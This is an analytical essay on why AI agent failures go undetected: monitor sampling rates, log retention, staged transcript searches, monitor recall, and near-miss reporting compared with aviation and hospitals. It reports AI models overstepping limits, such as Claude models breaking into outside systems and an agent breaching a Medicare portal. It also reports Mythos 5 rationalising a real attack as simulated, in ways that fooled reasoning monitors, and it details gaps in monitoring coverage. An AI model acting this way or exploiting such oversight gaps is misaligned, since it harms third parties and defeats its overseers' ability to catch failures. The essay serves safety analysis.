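Here Nps is 0.1, so the chance of keeping at least one failure is about 9.5%. In the other roughly 90% of cases, the operator's sample contains no failures, even though the agent failed about ten times. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the operator would have to keep 30% of all runs.

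Real sampling rates can be far below that. Anthropic's Risk Report gives the rates at which automated monitors read the company's internal AI traffic, and ai.rud.is and thezvi both list them. The hypothetical last column below applies the same failure rate to a million runs of each kind, with one chance of selection per run.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads | Chance of reading at least one failed run |
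| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | Over 99.9% |
| Possibly impactful tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 92% |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 39% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.2% |

According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. The odds of catching them may have been better than the table suggests. If the monitor samples individual requests, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one request from a run of 100. It reads the prompt as well as the reply, so that one request may include much of what came before it in the run.

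These rates apply to monitoring, not storage. Anthropic says it logs most of the traffic it leaves out of monitoring, so it can go back and read more. An operator that samples before storage can't go back to the records it dropped.

Anthropic excludes some kinds of use from monitoring, and admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. thezvi objects that no kind of use should be completely exempt from monitoring, and that a monitor could easily give every output a small random chance of review. Reviewing a tiny random sample would take few resources, so I see little objection on that ground.

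It would mainly be useful because a model could not rule out being observed. It would be much less useful for estimating how often rare failures happen.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for a sample that contains no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

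(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a large number n of sampled runs contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For the operator who kept 1% of a million runs and found nothing wrong, n = 10,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so the full million could contain up to 300 failures. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the operator would need 300,000 clean runs. At a sampling rate of 0.02%, that would take 1.5 billion runs. For Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts, n was 30, so the bound is 10%, or about 38 of the 378 transcripts.

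The rule assumes that runs are sampled at random and that the reader recognises every failure in the sample. If whole customers are sampled instead, we learn little about the other customers from 10,000 runs by five of them. If the reader is a monitor with a recall of 50%, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only to the period sampled, so an update to the model or its tools can make it obsolete.

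### Retention periods and detection delays

A stored trace is useful only if someone looks for it before the operator deletes it. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for developers allowed it to keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Microsoft had the same limit for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and Google's limit for its Gemini developer service was 55 days. Operators may have to keep records longer for legal reasons, and contracts can shorten the period, to zero for some business customers.

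Anthropic is moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for customers who now have zero retention, according to ai.rud.is. The company argues that a hacking campaign or an attempt to develop a weapon may consist of requests that each look harmless. It says it has caught several attacks on its customers, made through stolen accounts or keys, only by looking across many requests over time.

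Thirty days is short compared with the delays in Anthropic's recent incidents. Anthropic dates the earliest of its models' break-ins during security tests to April 2026, and it reported them on July 30 (*Improving our alignment and security practices*, 2026). The invented police tip described in Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) took about two months to come to light. The table compares some of these delays with a hypothetical 30-day limit.

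| Event | Delay before discovery | Records left under a 30-day limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude quietly declined parts of a research task | 3 days | All |
| Contractors used a stolen key to reach unreleased models | Several weeks | Perhaps not the earliest |
| Claude models broke into outside systems during tests | About three months for the earliest | None of the earliest |
| Classifiers were off on the feedback platforms | Eleven months | The last month |

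If traffic on the feedback platforms was steady, about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges took place in the last month. Anthropic could check all 133 million because the limits on customers' data didn't apply to its own feedback data. It also still had its test transcripts, and *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later search of about 481 million of them.

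Even a search on that scale can't include a run whose transcript no longer exists. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, has asked Anthropic what period its first search of 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company can now affirm that the three incidents it found were the only ones. Whether Anthropic can affirm this depends partly on the period the search covered.

Deletion also skews the evidence that remains. Engineers notice a crash within minutes, while its trace still exists. A wrong payment may surface only in a quarterly audit, two months after its trace was deleted. Engineers then have full traces of the failures noticed quickly, but only accounting entries for the others. The known delays in finding failures become misleading too. If people find failures by reading logs, and the logs are kept for 30 days, every failure they find will be at most 30 days old, even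 if others have gone unnoticed for longer.

Some providers keep suspicious conversations longer than ordinary ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as violations. This is a sensible compromise between privacy and investigation, but a dangerous conversation is kept longer only if the systems detect it. When a classifier is off, as on the feedback platforms, it flags nothing, and a provider with such a policy would delete dangerous conversations as soon as harmless ones.

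Providers still have good reasons to delete logs. Prompts can contain medical records, legal advice and trade secrets, which can't be stolen from the provider once it has deleted them. According to ai.rud.is, some highly regulated customers are likely to leave Anthropic over the change. A customer with zero retention can also keep its own logs under its own rules, which may be better for a hospital or a bank, but it has to set them up. If the airline has a zero-retention contract and its software uses OpenTelemetry's defaults, which leave out messages and tool arguments, neither company has the text of the conversation in which the agent paid the refund twice.

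## Recorded failures that nobody finds

Suppose the airline does keep the full trace of each of its agent's million runs, and in 1,000 of those runs the agent paid the same refund twice. A full trace can be as long as a novel, so one person might read one a day. The airline has to leave almost all of the reading to software, which will miss some of the double refunds.

### Searching in stages

A search of this size normally starts with quick methods and moves to slower ones. Someone first decides which transcripts to scan. A simple filter, such as a program that looks for web addresses or the name of a certain tool, then discards most of them. A language model reads the rest and flags the suspicious ones, and people read some or all of those, as Anthropic's staff did when they checked the human-feedback platforms.

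As with the five stages from event to correction, the chances multiply:

total recall = scope coverage × filter recall × model recall × human recall

Scope coverage is the share of failures whose transcripts are in the set someone chose to scan. Each recall is again measured only on the failures that reached that stage.

Say that 200 of the airline's 1,000 double refunds are in the logs of a subsidiary that nobody thought to include, so scope coverage is 0.8. The filter keeps traces that show two or more refund calls. It discards 240 of the remaining 800 failures, because in those runs the payment software repeated the request by itself and the trace shows only one call. Filter recall is therefore 0.7. The model recognises 504 of the 560 failures that it reads, which is 0.9. If the human reviewers confirm every one of them, the total is

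0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50

A team that tested only the model would measure 90% recall, but the whole search finds half of the failures. A perfect model would raise that share to only 56%.

A later stage can throw out a false alarm but can't recover a transcript that an earlier stage discarded, so it makes sense to keep the filter loose and have the model read more transcripts. If the airline's filter kept 95% of the double refunds, total recall would be 68%.

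Human reviewers can also miss recorded failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These reviewers were judging training tasks, not incidents, and Anthropic doesn't say how many flags they got wrong. But people who check the results of a transcript search do the same job under similar pressure. In the airline's case, if reviewers dismissed one correct flag in ten, the total would fall from 50% to 45%.

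### Anthropic's search for break-ins

The best-documented search of this kind found the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic began looking through its old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the end of that day it had found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified the three incidents the next day. The evidence had gone unread for up to three months, but finding it took only a day. Outsiders were unlikely to report the incidents, because neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

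To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent works through the files and decides where to look next. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set from tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the incidents, staff came across this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January.

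An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of a flaw in the test. It then broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when its computing budget ran out.

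The July search found three of the four incidents now known, so its recall for incidents this serious was at most 75%. The fourth was in transcripts the search didn't cover. As far as later searching could tell, the agent had found every such incident in the transcripts it did cover, so a complete list of the tests with internet access would have helped more than a better model. Staff found the gap only when they had to assemble files for an outsider.

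Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

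Stan writes that finding the four incidents required scanning 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic already knew of all four when it started the wider scan. Scanning the extra 480 million or so transcripts provided some assurance that there wasn't a fifth incident.

The assurance the scan provides depends on its recall, the share of such incidents it finds. It found all four known incidents, but a scan with 47% recall would also do so about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out only a recall below about half. Even this is generous, since Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like before it designed the scan. Planted test cases would provide a firmer estimate.

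The scan also covered only one kind of failure. Its first stage discarded transcripts without signs of internet access, so a clean result is weak evidence that no harm occurred inside the company's own network, such as the sub-agent's deletion of other people's jobs on a computing cluster.

### Reasoning text as evidence

In July, Anthropic reported what its models had believed during the break-ins. In September it took part of this back.

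The disagreement is mostly about Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but it did. It built a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then wrote that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and it kept to that claim for the rest of the run.

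In July, Anthropic largely took these statements at face value. It wrote that Claude believed the registry was part of the simulation, and it judged all three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In its September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had written. The company now describes the reasoning as biased, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on.

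In one of the experiments that led to the change, researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received from its tools during the incident, showing each result by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described the result as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but hardly ever did so during the run.

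The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, and edited the evidence it saw. When they strengthened the signs that the target was a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

In a third experiment, the researchers stopped the run at various points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

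Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. In one version of the replays, the tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. The model never uploaded the package by its original route in those replays, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its statements about a simulation may therefore have had some connection with its actions, but they were a poor guide to whether it would stop when the evidence was strong without being explicit.

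The software around a model records the tool calls and results in a trace, but the model itself writes the reasoning text while pursuing the task under investigation. That text is useful evidence, but it needs checking against the recorded calls and results. Only the reasoning text could have shown that Mythos 5 had noticed signs of the real internet and explained them away. Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

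A transcript search can miss a recorded failure if the monitor accepts the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries the company most, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. They caught the other incidents. A separate set of monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

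A search also can't rely on every model to describe its situation in the same way. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation. SecurityWeek reports that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated organisation in only 1%. A filter for mentions of simulations, a natural choice after the Mythos 5 case, would have missed this incident.

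Training can make the reasoning in logs less informative without changing which fields the logs contain. Anthropic found that in a fraction of its training runs, it had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

### Months between a failure and its discovery

On July 18, 2026, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model that was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. The tip described a made-up memory of someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The department called the delay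 unacceptable.

The police had their own record of the tip all along, but the department's system had marked it as spam and homicide investigators never received it. That kept a false lead out of the investigation, but it also meant that nobody there would ask Anthropic about the tip.

Even a monitor that read this transcript in July might not have flagged it. Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not rule out forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with these instructions would have found no obvious breach, and a form that goes through looks like a success in the trace. To catch the failure, the monitor would have had to notice that an AI model can't have seen anyone near a crime scene.

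Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms among four types of behaviour that the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. The tip therefore doesn't contradict the 481-million-transcript scan, which ruled out only further cases of similar or greater severity. But it shows that milder failures were still coming to light weeks after the scan's results became public.

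OpenAI's cases have also become public late. By October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

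Those two dates don't show how long OpenAI took to find the breach and how long it then took to tell the government, and the two delays need different fixes. With the police tip, Anthropic took eight times as long to find the failure as to report it, so a stricter reporting deadline would have saved nine days at most. Stan points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that rarely searches its logs can therefore meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happen.

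Delays of this length also make recent counts too low. If staff take two or three months to find a typical failure, the figures for the latest quarter will keep rising for months after it ends. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June. Its agents may have behaved better in August and September, or OpenAI may not yet have found the failures from those months.

### Checking one monitor against another

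Measuring a monitor's recall requires knowing how many failures occurred, and nobody knows that for ordinary traffic. Developers often compare the monitor with a better one instead.

Anthropic did this with a method called self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in October. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether it refused, whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with one sentence of explanation.

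The method adds little computation because the model already has the conversation in working memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the additional computation at less than 2%, while some separate safety models need almost a quarter of a system's computing power. With so little added computation, a company can assess every conversation instead of a sample.

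On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, and would equal recall (the share of all harmful conversations caught) only if self-assessment did equally well on the harmful conversations the classifier misses. The comparison doesn't measure that.

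Write ρ for the stronger classifier's own recall, and β for the share of its misses that self-assessment flags. If all of the stronger classifier's flags are correct, then

recall of self-assessment = 0.78ρ + β(1 − ρ)

The table shows how widely this can vary for hypothetical values of ρ.

| Recall of the stronger classifier | Self-assessment flags none of its misses | Flags 78% of them | Flags all of them |
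| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 50% | 39% | 78% | 89% |
| 20% | 16% | 78% | 96% |

If the stronger classifier is nearly perfect, the published figure is about right whatever β is. If it finds half of the harmful conversations, the true recall could be anywhere from 39% to 89%.

Two things suggest that β is lower than 78%. First, if one language model misjudges a conversation, another is more likely than usual to misjudge it too. Second, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude to make these assessments by imitating examples from a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude may have learned that model's mistakes, and if the stronger classifier resembles Mythos Preview, it and Claude will agree partly because they are wrong about the same conversations.

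The same caution applies to a test of four models of different sizes, in which the share of violations flagged rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to keep improving as the models do. That is plausible, but as models become more capable, their agreement with one another might also grow faster than their accuracy.

In another, more reassuring experiment, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. The model still found these violations almost as well as before, with a recall of at least 80% for fraud. This suggests that the method can recognise kinds of misuse that are missing from its training data.

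Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 gives two examples. One business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. In September, the method uncovered a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams.

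These finds are better evidence for the method than the 78%, because the company's existing monitors had missed them. A comparison between monitors doesn't count such finds as successes. If Anthropic calculated the false-positive rate against the same stronger classifier, a harmful conversation that self-assessment flagged and the classifier missed would count as a false positive.

Andrew O'Shei, a university lecturer and independent critic, objects to having the model judge its own conversation. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that a prompt clever enough to get a harmful answer out of a model may also influence the assessment that follows. A small, separate filter understands less, but the user hasn't been persuading it to cooperate. The Mythos 5 case lends some support to the concern about influence, since even a separate monitor accepted the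 model's account of its situation. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, and Anthropic describes self-assessment as an additional layer.

The system is used to find misuse afterwards, not to stop it. When researchers used it to block requests, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a refusal can try another wording. Anthropic therefore runs it silently. Each night it groups the day's flags by customer, and accounts with several serious flags go to the safety team.

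The grouping is necessary because harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. Self-assessment with 78% recall would flag 78 of them, and a 1% false-positive rate would add about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and no team could read them all. Sorting by account and urgency puts repeat offenders first, like the customer with 100,000 violations. But when a user asks for something dangerous only once, and the model rates the conversation as moderately urgent, reviewers may never open the flag, even though it is correct.

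## Why near misses go unreported

A company can record a failure, keep the record, find it, and still not count it as an incident. The OECD's definition of an incident, for example, requires harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, so definitions like this exclude it.

### Three near misses and their log entries

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes a command that would delete the customer database. When the software asks for permission, the engineer reads the command and clicks "deny". The log now shows a tool call that the user refused, just as it would if the engineer had refused a harmless command because of a typo in a folder name.

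In a luckier version of the airline's refund, the agent sends the second payment, but the payment service recognises the booking number and rejects the payment. The customer gets $300, the agent reports that amount, and the run is logged as a success. The rejected call is in the trace, among many others that failed because a card had expired.

Some near misses leave no log entry. If a clinic's AI agent attaches the wrong patient's test results to a letter and a nurse replaces them with the right ones before sending it, software that logs only sent letters will record one correct letter.

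Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. This was a near miss, but the tip was labeled spam, as an advertisement would be.

Near misses are worth reporting even when the permission prompt or the payment service did its job, because safeguards like these are rarely perfect. If engineers catch nine out of ten dangerous commands, then for every nine refusals in the log, we should expect that they approved about one dangerous command.

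Common advice on logging can also leave these events out. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a person confirm an agent's riskier actions, and that the system record the evidence, the model's uncertainty and the authorising rule behind every executed action. Requiring confirmation would produce more near misses like the coding agent's, but the recording requirement, taken literally, wouldn't cover them because they involve no executed action.

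### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

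The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. It offered a limited waiver of disciplinary action for prompt reports, but according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people distrusted a scheme run by the agency that enforced the rules. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information, and proposed NASA instead.

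NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report an event in which they think safety was compromised. Experts screen each report and alert the relevant organisations to anything urgent. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, assign standard codes and add the result to a public database.

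A person who reports within 10 days gets limited immunity from FAA penalties. The FAA is not allowed to ask who sent a report, and NASA is not allowed to tell it. The protection has exceptions. For example, NASA forwards reports of criminal offences instead of processing them, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

Removing identities from reports also removes information. Until 1995, NASA deleted each aircraft's make and model, so nobody can use the older reports to check whether one type of plane had a recurring fault.

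The FAA warns that the reports should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends. Some people don't know the system exists, some groups are more eager to report than others, and people are less likely to report an event that seems minor. The immunity may also distort the counts, since someone who has broken a rule has an extra reason to report. Nobody investigates most reports, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. The FAA considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards, and one good description may be enough to identify a hazard.

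*An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Research Council, 2009) explains that to find out how common an event is, researchers need a sample in which every flight or pilot had a known chance of being selected. People who choose to report are not such a sample.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

Measuring underreporting requires a count of events that doesn't depend on reports. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did this for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The office first identified patients who had been harmed in hospital, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded those events.

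HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (January 2012) found that 14% of patient harm events reached incident reporting systems. Another 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but did not report this time. Staff did not see the remaining 61% as reportable. Even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they commonly reported, the systems would have captured only 39% of the harm.

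The 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined harm among patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals were no more likely to have captured severe events than temporary ones. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

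The rise from 14% to 35% may reflect hospitals getting better at searching for events, rather than staff becoming more willing to report them. The later study also counted events captured by other surveillance systems, and most of the captured events were found by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time.

The follow-up also found that, among 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If those 48 are typical, about 8% of harm events led to a change (0.35 × 11/48). State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five.

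All these patients were harmed, and neither study measured near misses. But staff most often left out an event because they didn't think it was harm, and that reason applies to every near miss.

Fear is another reason near misses go unreported. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that blame, stigma and worries about their careers suppress reports. It also cites a statistical study of American commercial aviation in which accidents "Granger-cause" voluntary reports, meaning that adding past accident numbers to past report numbers improves forecasts of reports. This doesn't prove that accidents cause the reports, but it's plausible that people take a hazard more seriously after someone has died.

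If so, near-miss reports are scarcest before the first accident, when they would be most useful, and a rise in reports after an accident may reflect more attention rather than more danger. Anthropic's search for break-ins, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted, fits this pattern.

### Close approaches near Washington

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines plane collided over the Potomac River, just before the plane was due to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The Air Current describes a nearly identical event at the same place on May 24, 2013, when a controller accidentally turned a helicopter the wrong way and a regional jet had to abort its landing.

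The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, looked for earlier warnings in reports and in position data such as radar tracks. The table shows some of its counts for helicopters and airplanes near the airport, taken from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Source | Period | Events | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airline programmes | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
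| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| NASA's reporting system | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Position data: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 348 | 67 |
| Position data: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

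Most of the 15,214 events were probably not near misses in the ordinary sense. Two aircraft a nautical mile apart may be safe if the pilots can see each other, and the data don't show whether they could. But in 85 events, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about one for every 11,000 airline operations, and in all 85 the airliner was arriving.

The FAA defines a near midair collision as one in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports a hazard. About 67 encounters a year on the two helicopter routes met the distance test. The reporting systems in the table together received about 29 reports of close calls a year, some of which may have described the same event. Some pilots never knew how close the other aircraft was, and others had it in sight and didn't think there was anything to report.

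In March 2025, according to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the 15,214 events came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time". But the final report shows that the count came from radar data. Reading the voluntary reports more diligently would have turned up only a few dozen events.

One widely used indicator made Reagan National look fairly safe. It counts how often a system on airliners orders the pilots to climb or descend because a collision is close. Planes near the airport received 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally, which placed the airport 114th out of 257. But the system doesn't give these orders below 900 feet, and the airliners and helicopters were crossing lower than that, close to the runway. PSA required its pilots to report these orders but not the milder alerts that can still sound at lower altitudes.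 About half of the airliners at the airport didn't store the milder alerts for later analysis.

The FAA also had software that automatically flags risky encounters. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers didn't normally look for voluntary reports of the same event.

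The people who could have changed how they flew often didn't have the data. PSA had no access to the radar counts. The Army didn't take part in the main data-sharing programme or collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

Staff at the control tower did use the reports. They identified a danger spot where the aircraft later collided and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but met resistance within the FAA. Price (2026) adds in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

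The NTSB concluded that several sources had shown the risk, but limited access to the data and limited use of it had kept the industry and the government from addressing the risk. Nobody could easily tell whether Reagan National was worse than other airports, because there was no standard definition of "too close". The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition, publish a database of such encounters, and tell the operators involved while the relevant data still exist.

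### Why uneventful runs belong in the data

Analysts who look only at near misses can be misled. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers and managers discussed the O-rings by telephone the night before Challenger's launch because the forecast was 31°F (about −1°C). They had a plot of earlier flights on which O-rings had suffered "thermal distress". The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* defines this as erosion, excessive heating or gas blowing past the seal. These flights were near misses because the seals were damaged but the shuttle returned safely.

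The plot showed seven flights. The coldest, at 53°F, had three damaged O-rings, the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the other five had one each. The points formed a rough U, and the group concluded that there was no evidence of a temperature effect in the flight history. Some participants still wanted to wait for warmer weather, including Roger Boisjoly, who argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered.

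Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) wrote *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* to show what statistics could have added. Its introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, explains that the plot omitted the flights without damage because people felt they contributed no information about temperature. All 16 of those flights took place at 66°F or above.

| Temperature at launch | Flights with damaged O-rings | Flights without damage |
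| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

Anyone who sees only the middle column finds four damaged flights in the cold and three in the warmth, which looks like no pattern. With the last column, the damage rate is 4 out of 4 in the cold and 3 out of 19, or 16%, in the warmth. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

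C(7, 4) ÷ C(23, 4) = 35 ÷ 8,855 ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. Dalal and colleagues used a fuller model, in which the probability of damage varies smoothly with temperature. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at 2% or more if NASA had waited for 60°F. The first figure is uncertain, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature.

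The design critic Edward Tufte argued that the engineers had the information they needed and displayed it badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* objects that Tufte passed judgement without being sure of the facts. Whoever was at fault, the omission is easy to repeat with AI agents. If a company collects every dangerous command that an engineer refused but keeps no details of ordinary runs, it can't tell whether a new model version proposes such commands more often or is just used more.

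### The case for reporting AI near misses

Serious harm from an AI agent may be too rare to learn from quickly. Suppose an agent has a near miss in one run out of 10,000 and causes serious harm in one out of a million. In 100,000 runs, its operator can expect ten near misses and has a 90% chance of seeing no serious harm. If an update triples both rates, the next 100,000 runs will produce about 30 near misses, a clear warning, but the operator will still have a 74% chance of seeing no serious harm.

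Near misses may also help users judge how far to trust an agent. Severe failures may be too rare to correct the growing overreliance that Kasneci and Kasneci describe. But an engineer who hears about last month's refused deletions has a reason to keep reading the permission prompts.

A report can also reach other companies, which the United crew's warning never did. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting adverse events, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. They focus on harms that arise in practice, but near misses matter too, because the same flaw in a widely used model can cause a near miss at one company and a disaster at another. The public AI Incident Database has a category, "issues", for harms that have not yet occurred. Whether reporting is legally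 required depends on each law's threshold.

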